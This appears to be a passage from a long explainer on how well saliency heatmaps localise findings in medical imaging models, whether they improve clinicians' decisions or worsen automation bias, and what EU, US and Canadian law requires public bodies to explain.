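*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) shows why control regions matter. On 637 cases from the PadChest collection, the medical model MedGemma placed 3.7% of its attention inside the box around the finding, less than in a shifted box (4.2%) or a random box of the same size (4.8%).

The study also scored heatmaps for several vision-language models against 643 outlines that Saporta and colleagues had published. Heatmaps from a method that multiplies gradients by attention peaked inside the outline in 44% to 51% of cases, but at most 20% of their heat fell there. Whether such a map appears to agree with the outlines therefore depends on the measure. Two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays clearly beat a shuffled control on every measure, which suggests that the test can detect good localisation.

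In a study accepted at the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2026, researchers at IIIT Hyderabad compared heatmaps from four vision-language models with radiologists' markings. According to the Russian news article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), they used three public collections and a sample of patients with a collapsed lung. MAIRA-2 had the best overlap scores, followed by MedGemma-4B and two versions of LLaVA. On typical cases, though, the models did no better than simple anatomical templates. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed image-specific localisation only where a finding differed clearly from the usual pattern.

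The New Indian Express reports that removing diagnostic information made localisation worse. The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. That would fit the result for typical cases, since a disease's name is often enough to guess its location.

Two radiologists then judged heatmaps for 124 cases and rated MedGemma above MAIRA-2, although MAIRA-2 had scored higher on overlap. The researchers argue that a broader map can be more useful than one that fits the lesion tightly, because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality to see how far the disease extends. Only two radiologists took part, and neither article reports how large the differences were. The radiologists rated plausibility and the overlap scores measured localisation, so neither ranking shows which model relied more on the disease.

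Training a model on where radiologists look may not bring its heatmaps closer to expert attention either. *CheXthought* (2026) compared a model trained on radiologists' written reasoning with one also trained on where they had looked. On 300 X-rays, an adjusted correlation between Grad-CAM maps and human attention averaged 0.083 for the first model and −0.004 for the second.

### Heatmaps for dense and non-dense breasts

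An average localisation score can hide differences between groups of people. Jaheen notes that earlier comparisons of heatmaps between demographic groups in medical imaging had no outlined lesions, so they could not show whether a difference between maps was a difference in quality. The mammography audit, a single-author preprint by Jaheen, compares women with dense and non-dense breasts. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do, and can hide a cancer.

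The audit covers 1,345 views of malignant lesions from 751 patients, and 632 of the views show dense breasts. A view is one image of one breast, taken from above or from the side. Jaheen trained three types of convolutional network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, and split the data so that each network's heatmaps covered only patients who were not in its training data. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

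A map scored a hit if its peak lay within 5 millimetres of the lesion. Jaheen also computed an energy lift, which compares the heat per pixel inside the lesion with the heat per pixel in the rest of the breast:

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/|M|}{(1 - E)/(|B| - |M|)}$$

A uniform map scores 0 whatever the size of the lesion, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of heat per pixel in the lesion to heat per pixel in the rest of the breast. If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and receives 10% of the heat, this ratio is about 5.4, or 2.4 bits. The audit mixes a small amount of a uniform map into each heatmap so that the score stays finite when the lesion gets no heat.

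Grad-CAM peaks hit 44% of lesions in dense breasts and 58% in non-dense breasts. A random peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance does not explain the difference. The table gives the gaps for all three methods, with negative values where the maps were worse in dense breasts.

| Measure and method | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment for case mix |
|---|---|---|
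| Energy lift, Grad-CAM | −0.86 bits | −0.15 bits |
| Energy lift, Integrated Gradients | −0.62 bits | +0.10 bits |
| Energy lift, occlusion | −1.27 bits | −0.56 bits |
| Hits per 100 cancers, Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Hits per 100 cancers, Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Hits per 100 cancers, occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 |

Case mix means the kinds of lesions and images in each group. In dense breasts, 59% of the lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 32% in non-dense breasts. Heatmaps scored 1.81 bits lower on calcifications than on solid masses. The larger share of calcifications alone would lower the average score for dense breasts by about $0.27 \times 1.81 \approx 0.49$ bits, even if density did not affect the heatmaps for any given kind of lesion.

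Jaheen used a regression to adjust for lesion type, lesion size, breast size, view and a few other factors. The adjustment removed 81% of the gap in energy lift for Grad-CAM, all of it for Integrated Gradients and 54% for occlusion. It also removed about half of the gaps in hits.

Only occlusion kept a statistically significant gap in the main test, and that result is fragile. The gap was −1.19 bits for EfficientNet but only −0.07 for ResNet-50. The main regression also assumed that case mix affects all three methods equally. The data did not support this assumption, and when Jaheen dropped it, the gaps were between −0.17 and −0.24 bits and none was significant.

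It isn't obvious that an auditor should adjust for lesion type. If dense tissue hides masses, radiologists find fewer of them, and calcifications make up more of the known cancers. Adjusting for lesion type would then remove part of the effect of density. Patients with dense breasts also receive the worse maps, whatever the statistical reason. With an adjustment only for breast size, view and a marker of the scanner or site, Grad-CAM's gap was still −0.51 bits.

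### Controls for the image, the network and the lesion

Jaheen used three controls to find out where the gaps came from. One was a map made without a network, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one to mark small spots that stand out. It scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there are less conspicuous. The unadjusted gaps for the real heatmaps exceeded this difference by 0.18 to 0.83 bits, but only the excess for occlusion remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

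As another control, Jaheen replaced the learned weights with random ones. For the methods and networks tested this way, the heatmaps then had no density gap, so the gap must depend at least partly on something the networks learned.

The most informative control directly measured how much the networks relied on the lesion. Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, recorded how far the malignancy score fell, and subtracted the average fall after filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. By this measure, the networks relied less on lesions in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment for case mix, though the adjusted result was exploratory and its interval only just excluded zero. Some of the maps that missed a lesion may therefore have correctly shown that the network relied little on it. Alternatively, filling in a lesion may change the picture less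 in a dense breast because the surrounding tissue is also white.

A removal test with ROAD supports the same conclusion. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the highest-ranked pixels first lowered the score more than removing the lowest-ranked ones first. After adjustment, the results did not differ significantly between dense and non-dense breasts. The heatmaps could therefore be fairly faithful on average and still locate cancers poorly.

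Every view in the audit contains a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the audit can't show what heatmaps highlight when dense tissue hides a cancer completely, or in screening, where most women have no lesion. The images are digitised films from a single collection, and most results come from one training run per network. The chance levels assume a random position in the breast, and none of the controls was a template of typical lesion positions.

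### Whether the model relied on the outlined region

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tests whether models rely on the image by masking the box that radiologists drew around a finding and counting how many correct answers change. For MedGemma-1.5-4B, 43% of 53 correct answers changed, compared with 7.5% when the mask covered a corner of the film. For LLaVA-Med-7B, none of 79 correct answers changed. A version of MedGemma that can't process images answered 84% of 80 questions correctly. If a model can answer without the film, a heatmap that highlights the disease is not evidence that the model used that part of the film to answer.

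A model may use the boxed region and still give the same answer when it is masked, because other parts of the film may contain enough evidence. Three human readers took the same test, and masking the box changed 0%, 23% and 34% of their correct answers. An expert's outline marks where a finding is, but the evidence for a diagnosis may extend beyond it.

False alarms need separate attention because a healthy person's film has no lesion to outline. Jaheen scored heatmaps only on views with a cancer, and the main comparison by Saporta and colleagues left out false positives. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, warn that a plausible heatmap can accompany a wrong prediction and mislead the hospital teams who inspect heatmaps before deployment. They propose reviewing the heatmaps of false positives as well.

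For films with an outlined lesion, a reviewer may face any of four situations, and the heatmap and outline alone show only which row of the table applies:

| | The output depends on the outlined region | The output does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap agrees with the outline | The heatmap is right about the region, but the reviewer still has to find out which feature in it matters. | The heatmap is misleading, perhaps because the lesion is conspicuous or in a typical place. The reviewer may approve a model that uses a shortcut. |
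| The heatmap disagrees with the outline | The heatmap has missed a region the model uses, or marks other evidence outside the outline. The reviewer may reject a sound model. | The heatmap may have exposed a shortcut, or it may be wrong too. The reviewer should edit the region it marks and run the model again. |

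## The effect of heatmaps on human decisions

The officer in the screening programme has to decide quickly and can't test a heatmap the way a reviewer with access to the model can. Researchers study whether a heatmap improves such decisions by having people judge cases with and without one.

### Four outcomes and automation bias

User studies measure at least four different outcomes:

- Liking: people say that they trust the heatmap, are satisfied with it or find it useful.
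- Understanding: they can say correctly how the model behaves, for example which images it will get wrong.
- Accuracy: they make more correct decisions with the heatmap than with the model's output alone.
- Error detection: they reject the model's output when it is wrong.

Error detection matters because people tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to make wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. A study can measure this bias only if it includes cases that the model gets wrong.

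A heatmap can raise accuracy and make error detection worse at the same time. If the model is right in a share $q$ of cases, and people decide correctly in a share $A_1$ of those cases and $A_0$ of the others, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = q A_1 + (1 - q) A_0$$

Suppose that a heatmap makes officers more inclined to agree with the model, whether or not it is right:

| | Accuracy when the model is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall, model right in 90% of cases | Overall, model right in 60% of cases |
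|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 85% | 50% | 81.5% | 71% |
| Score and heatmap | 90% | 35% | 84.5% | 68% |

With these invented figures, the heatmap helps when the model is right in more than 75% of cases and does harm below that. A trial in a clinic where the model works well would favour the heatmap, but the result could reverse in a clinic that uses a different style of marker.

### A review of 51 studies

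Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical imaging models. They searched five databases up to November 2025 and kept 51 studies out of 9,305 records. In 37 of the studies, the explanations were heatmaps or other attribution scores, and Grad-CAM was the most common method. The table shows how many studies explicitly measured each outcome.

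| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations did best on people's opinions of them and worst on automation bias, which few studies tested. Even "understandability" often means that clinicians rated an explanation as clear. In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists judged six types of model output and often overestimated how well they understood them.

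The evidence is thin. The median study had 10 participants, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. (Their three risk categories add up to 52 studies instead of 51.) They set their own sample-size thresholds, which they acknowledge are somewhat arbitrary. The studies were too different to pool, so the table gives a study of six doctors the same weight as one of 46. No study measured whether patients fared better, or whether clinicians learned over time when to distrust a model.

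The review also omits three of the larger experiments on chest X-rays, with 457, 223 and 85 participants. The largest study it covers, with 118 participants, tested non-experts, but the review counts them among its 861 clinicians.

### Accuracy with a heatmap added

To isolate the effect of a heatmap, a study has to compare decisions made with the model's output alone and decisions made with the heatmap added. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI scans. Each surgeon read 25 scans, first unaided, then with the model's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Ud Din and colleagues give the surgeons' accuracy as 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added.

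The last step, from 87.7% to 88.5%, was a gain of about 7 of 875 readings and was not statistically significant. Since the heatmap always came last, this gain may have come from looking at the scan again. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% were wrong. Jin and Fatehi selected SmoothGrad from 16 methods using a computational test of how truthful the explanations were, so a careless choice of method is unlikely to explain the result.

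Ud Din and colleagues cite the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of their 23 positive results for accuracy, although the prediction alone produced 5.2 of those 6 percentage points. They allow comparisons with either no explanation or no AI at all, so the 23 studies don't show how often the explanation itself helped.

Two other controlled studies in the review found no benefit from heatmaps. In one, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate with coloured maps than with the predictions alone. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer saw progressively more detail, from the model's confidence to a map of the tumour and then a map with confidence values. They were less accurate with the added detail than with the simplest display, while their trust stayed the same.

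Results from live use are mixed. Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 emergency physicians didn't change their diagnoses when a COVID-19 model gave them predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work. The heatmaps may have added nothing, or the physicians may have ignored the predictions. In another live study, an explainable system significantly improved diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries from ultrasound video at three centres. The review describing this study doesn't report how much of the gain came from the explanations.

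### Studies in which explanations helped

The best evidence that explanations help physicians diagnose from X-rays comes from Gaube and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024). The study tested explanations drawn as marks on the X-ray with 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. The marks improved the non-radiologists' diagnoses (p = 0.042) but had no significant effect on the radiologists' diagnoses (p = 0.12). These p-values don't establish that the effect differed between the two groups, but marks plausibly help most when someone might not otherwise look in the right place.

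The title of Gaube and colleagues' paper limits this benefit to correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limit because its participants received only correct advice. Such studies show that explanations can help people accept a correct output, but not what happens when the output is wrong.

Some smaller studies in the review also found that heatmaps improved accuracy. Two compared readers before and after they saw the explanations, but these studies had only four and nine participants, and Ud Din and colleagues rated both at high risk of bias. A third, with 16 participants, found that maps from a lower layer of the network, in the traditional colours, led to more accurate decisions than maps from a higher layer. The design of a heatmap may therefore affect accuracy, so a poor result for one design doesn't rule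 out a better result for another.

### The study with deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues tested error detection directly in a 2023 JAMA study. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 231 of them to see a model's predictions alone and 226 to see the predictions with explanations.

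Each participant reviewed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the participant judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present. The first two cases had no model predictions and provided a baseline. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that the next six included predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The last case included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

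The researchers had deliberately trained the biased models to rely on something irrelevant. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmap marked signs of low bone density, which is common at that age, instead of signs of pneumonia. *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?*, a paper on urology images, mentions another bias, based on obesity.

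Baseline accuracy was 73%. The table gives the changes from it in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the models were biased, clinicians' accuracy fell to about 62% without heatmaps and 64% with them. It fell mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have (lower specificity). The heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 percentage points lost, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study can't rule out a small protective effect, but the effect it measured was much smaller than regulators might hope for.

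By these figures, a small share of biased cases would cancel the model's benefit. Without heatmaps, clinicians would do worse with the model than on their own if more than about a fifth of their cases resembled the biased ones ($2.9 / 14.2 \approx 0.20$). With heatmaps, the limit would be about a third ($4.4 / 13.5 \approx 0.33$), although the gap between these two limits is as uncertain as the differences used to calculate it.

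Jabbour expected the heatmaps to expose the bias because they clearly marked areas unrelated to the disease. But a clinician who sees colour on the bones still has to work out that bone density reveals age and that the model is using age to predict pneumonia. Imaging specialists might have made this connection more often than the participants did. The study used a web survey, where people may pay less attention than they would with a real patient, and the participants were younger than average for their professions.

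Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment outside their 51 studies, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps combined with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed the heatmaps by hand, so errors by a heatmap algorithm can't explain this result. In an eye-tracking study, physicians looked at explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

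### When the explanation looks right but the model is wrong

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) examined how the quality of an explanation affects people's ability to detect a model's errors. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with the model's suggestion, which appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct.

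Written explanations led to significant over-reliance on the model, and adding a heatmap reduced it. Text and a heatmap together were the most useful of the explanations tested. This is evidence in favour of heatmaps, though part of their benefit was in reducing over-reliance that the text had caused.

The effect of an explanation depended on whether its quality matched that of the suggestion. A poorly rated explanation helped participants notice a wrong suggestion, but it also made them doubt a correct one. A highly rated explanation misled them when the suggestion was wrong. In one example, the model incorrectly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and convincing explanations led participants to agree.

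These ratings measure clinical correctness, not faithfulness. A perfectly faithful heatmap can mark a real shadow that the model has mistaken for tuberculosis, and the officer will find the wrong score more convincing. Heatmaps help people catch errors only to the extent that wrong outputs tend to come with odd-looking maps.

Jabbour and colleagues' biased models also had odd-looking maps, yet the participants didn't benefit significantly. The results may differ because of how closely people examined the explanations. Kayser and colleagues asked their participants after every case whether the explanation had been useful, and doubled the pay of the top 20%. An officer with a queue of people outside the van has less reason to examine every heatmap.

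Clinicians also tend to judge a model by whether its heatmap confirms their own view. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) showed X-rays of arms and hands to 12 UK radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports. The more closely the Grad-CAM map matched the area a radiographer had already identified, the more the radiographer trusted the model (a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6). Trust was less strongly correlated with agreement on the diagnosis itself (0.3 to 0.4). The radiographers almost never said they would change their decision. Because their own consensus served as the correct answer, the study can't show whether they should have changed it.

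Rosenbacke and colleagues describe related behaviour among physicians and pharmacists who used non-image decision support for cancer drugs. Some skipped the explanations because reading them took time or seemed redundant, and others looked for confirmation of what they already thought. In a follow-up with 41 practitioners, participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations.

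### People without medical training

Most of these participants could read an X-ray themselves and compare the model's output with their own judgement, which the officer can't do reliably. Gaube and colleagues' result for non-radiologists suggests that the officer might benefit more from a correct mark, but is probably also less likely to recognise a wrong one.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with 166 people on ordinary image classification. Each participant saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. The researchers measured trust and satisfaction, and tested how well participants could estimate the classifier's accuracy and predict which images it would classify correctly. They also scored the heatmaps with mathematical metrics for faithfulness, stability, simplicity and localisation.

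The results differed across the three kinds of measure. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. Guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, and the researchers had predicted that it would also do best with users, but Grad-CAM improved people's abilities most. Some of the metrics were related to people's understanding, but often in an unexpected direction. A vendor's good score on a technical test is therefore a poor substitute for a test with the people who will use the heatmaps.

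Grad-CAM was the best of the three methods, but that doesn't make it good enough for screening. The participants in Labarta and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, did little better than guessing. Mistakes in both experiments harmed nobody, and neither experiment tested officials who have to justify decisions about people.

### Counterfactual images, similar cases and named concepts

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that other kinds of explanation are more promising than heatmaps. Their strongest evidence is a study that randomly assigned 118 people to see either counterfactual images (altered to change the model's answer) or LIME or LRP heatmaps. The counterfactual images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were non-experts, and the review reports no evidence that they made better medical decisions or caught more of the model's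 errors.

The evidence on errors comes from two studies by Cabitza and colleagues, which report the review's only positive results for automation bias. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, 10 clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, after which their accuracy improved and their trust better matched the model's reliability. Both samples are too small to count as low-risk under the review's rules. Both studies also changed how people worked with the model, so the benefit may have come from having to compare alternatives rather than from the type of explanation.

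Clinicians don't always prefer similar cases, either. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons mock-ups of five displays for use during pituitary surgery. On a five-point satisfaction scale, heatmaps scored lowest, at 3.62, but not significantly lower than a display of two similar images, at 3.68. When the surgeons ranked the displays, they did not rank the similar images significantly differently from a display with no explanation. Maps of the model's certainty scored highest for satisfaction, at 4.18. These results are opinions about mock-ups, so they don't show which display would make surgery safer.

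In a study of fetal ultrasound at six hospitals, 46 clinicians judged concept-based explanations, which use named medical concepts, useful in about three quarters of cases, though this again measures whether clinicians liked them. In prostate MRI, 10 radiologists rated heatmaps poorly for trust and usefulness and found their localisation inaccurate. In a separate study, concept-based explanations helped seven radiologists score prostate MRI scans more accurately. The contrast is encouraging, but the two prostate studies had different designs and no shared control group.

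Developers could also withhold unreliable outputs instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who worked alone, with all of a model's predictions, or with only the correct ones. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to remove every wrong prediction, which no screening programme could do for a new patient. Even with every error removed, the method increased missed diagnoses, although it reduced the harm from automation bias overall.

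## What the law asks a public body to explain

If the officer recalls the woman whose X-ray scored 0.71, or closes her file and misses an infection, she may want to know why and to argue that the decision was wrong. What she can legally demand depends on where she lives, what kind of product the software is and how much the officer contributed to the decision.

### Three public uses of image models

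Tuberculosis screening programmes such as the Ugandan one described earlier use the software's score to decide who gets a sputum test, not to diagnose the disease. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has accepted such software as a substitute for a human reader when screening people aged 15 and over, so people may be recalled without human review. At least one product shows a heatmap.

The French tax administration runs image recognition on aerial photographs to find buildings and swimming pools that owners have not declared. By 2022, a trial in nine départements had found about 20,000 undeclared pools. The administration uses the output to choose which owners to contact, and a tax officer is supposed to check each detection before anyone gets a bill. The outline that the software traces around a pool is the model's output, not an explanation of it, but the owner can check it against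 what is on the property.

In July 2025 the British government announced plans to test facial age estimation on asylum seekers whose age is in dispute. The model estimates a person's age from a photograph to help an official decide whether to treat them as a child, which affects their housing and care. If the model estimated that a boy who says he is 17 was 19, a heatmap with red around his eyes would not explain why.

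These uses differ in how easily someone can show that the model is wrong. People can check whether a pool exists, and a sputum test can usually settle a suspicion of tuberculosis. A boy without papers may have no independent proof of his age, so he depends much more on the explanation.

### The duty to give reasons

Public authorities had to justify their decisions long before they used image models. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an official who stops someone's welfare payments should state the reasons and the evidence relied on. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but in *Doody* (1993) the House of Lords required them for prisoners serving life sentences. One reason was that a prisoner who doesn't know the reasons for a decision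 can't tell whether it contains an error that a court could correct.

Reasons of this kind connect facts to a rule. In the woman's case, the fact might be a shadow at the top of her right lung, and the rule might be that the programme recalls anyone who scores above 0.5. She can dispute either one, but only if she knows what it is. She might reply that the shadow is a scar from an old illness and bring an earlier X-ray to prove it, or that the programme set its cut-off for people with symptoms and she has none.

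### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a specific right. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right has several conditions:

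- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
- The person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right.

A human may have taken the decision, so an officer who looks at every X-ray does not remove the right.

The most important limit here is that Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III, excluding point 2 of that list, on critical infrastructure. The Act also treats a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only on this basis.

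Chest X-ray software is normally a medical device, so a patient in an ordinary screening programme would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Someone screened at a border could have one, because point 7(b) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess a risk, including a health risk, posed by a person entering the country. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give as an example a system that flags individual travellers for medical checks because of a possible infection. A migrant whom an authority flags on arrival using a tuberculosis model could therefore have a right to an explanation that a patient screened with the same model in a van in a city suburb would probably lack.

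Annex III is an exhaustive list of eight areas, and taxation is not one of them. A recital of the Act also says that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems. The owner of an undeclared pool would therefore probably have to rely on tax law and data protection law.

Age estimation is harder to classify. The European Commission does not regard age as a sensitive characteristic, so a system that only estimates age falls outside the rules on sorting people by biometric data. If a border authority uses the estimate to assess the risk a person poses, the system could fall under point 7(b). Point 7(c) covers systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, including systems whose outputs support or challenge evidence. A system whose estimate contradicts a boy's account of his age seems to fit that description, at least where his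 age is relevant to the application, though the draft does not include this example.

Whether point 7(d) covers face comparison also depends on the purpose. It applies to systems that recognise or identify people in border control, except for verifying travel documents. A gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph probably falls under the exception, but a camera that searches for her face in a database does not.

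| Use | Likely route to high-risk status | Right under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis screening in the community | Annex I, as a medical device | Probably not |
| Health-risk flags for individual travellers | Annex III, point 7(b) | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| Aerial images for property tax | Probably none | Probably not |
| Age estimates in an asylum file | Perhaps Annex III, point 7(c) | Perhaps |
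| Matching a face to a passport photograph | Probably none under point 7(d) | Probably not |

These readings are provisional because the guidelines are only a draft. The consultation on them closed on 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Flagging or scoring an individual traveller usually counts as profiling. The European Commission would also assess combined modules as one system, so a vendor could not avoid the rules by selling the score and the referral rule separately.

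### Transparency and oversight, and when the rules apply

Articles 13 and 14 protect the person indirectly, through the people who run the system. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or reverse it. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

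A heatmap could be one of those interpretation tools, but neither article requires one. A provider who includes one must still enable the officer to interpret the output correctly. The officer needs to know, at least, that a red patch can also appear when the model detected nothing.

Most of this does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on classification, requirements and operators' obligations for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The law firm Cobalt lists medical devices under the later date. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended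 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The Omnibus did not change or postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter and applies from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But the right it grants concerns decisions based on a "high-risk AI system", and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk, Article 6(2), does not apply until December 2027. A public body could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already identifies the systems, and that legislators would have listed Article 86 among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to postpone it.

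The rule for older systems raises a similar problem. It covers "this Regulation" as a whole, not just the postponed sections, so a literal reading might delay the right to an explanation for an unchanged public system until 2030. That would be strange, because the right is meant to help people challenge decisions. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to do so. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center (2025) has already written a manual for an Austrian ministry that covers how to respond to requests.

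### The logic involved in an automated decision

EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation, though for a narrower set of decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

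A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how her score was produced. The information also suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

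The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but complexity does not excuse a failure to explain. The person has to be able to understand which of her personal data were used in the decision. For profiling such as CK's, the Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result.

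The judgment also deals with trade secrets, which a vendor of image software is likely to invoke. A company that considers the information protected has to give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access in all such cases. A public body therefore can't refuse access just by saying that the vendor's model is confidential.

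The judgment may not cover the woman in the screening programme, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and an officer makes the decision in her case. But the Court interpreted that category broadly in *SCHUFA*, an earlier case on credit scoring. According to an article on Mondaq, producing a score already counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into or end a contract. A recall for a sputum test is not a contract, so a lawyer would have to argue for extending the reasoning. But an officer who can't read X-rays and follows the score almost every time is surely drawing strongly on it.

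If the recall did count as an automated decision, the GDPR would also restrict its use of health data. The programme would need either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases.

If the officer's judgement carries real weight, the woman may have neither right in an EU country, because Article 86 probably doesn't cover the medical device and the court's judgment doesn't cover a human decision. She could still request a copy of her personal data, which should include the X-ray and the score. It should probably also include the heatmap, because the software computed it from her image. These two provisions would not entitle her to an explanation of what the heatmap means.

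### The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the people who oversee them, and give those affected timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. The rules emphasize review more than explanation. An appeal is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the grounds for the decision, so the older duty to state reasons still matters.

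Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is much more specific about content. It applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. As amended in 2023, it requires a plain-language explanation when a decision with more than a minor impact denies someone a benefit or service. The explanation must cover the role of the system, the data, the criteria, the output and how to interpret it, and the principal factors behind the decision. A heatmap might illustrate the output, but it does not show the criteria.

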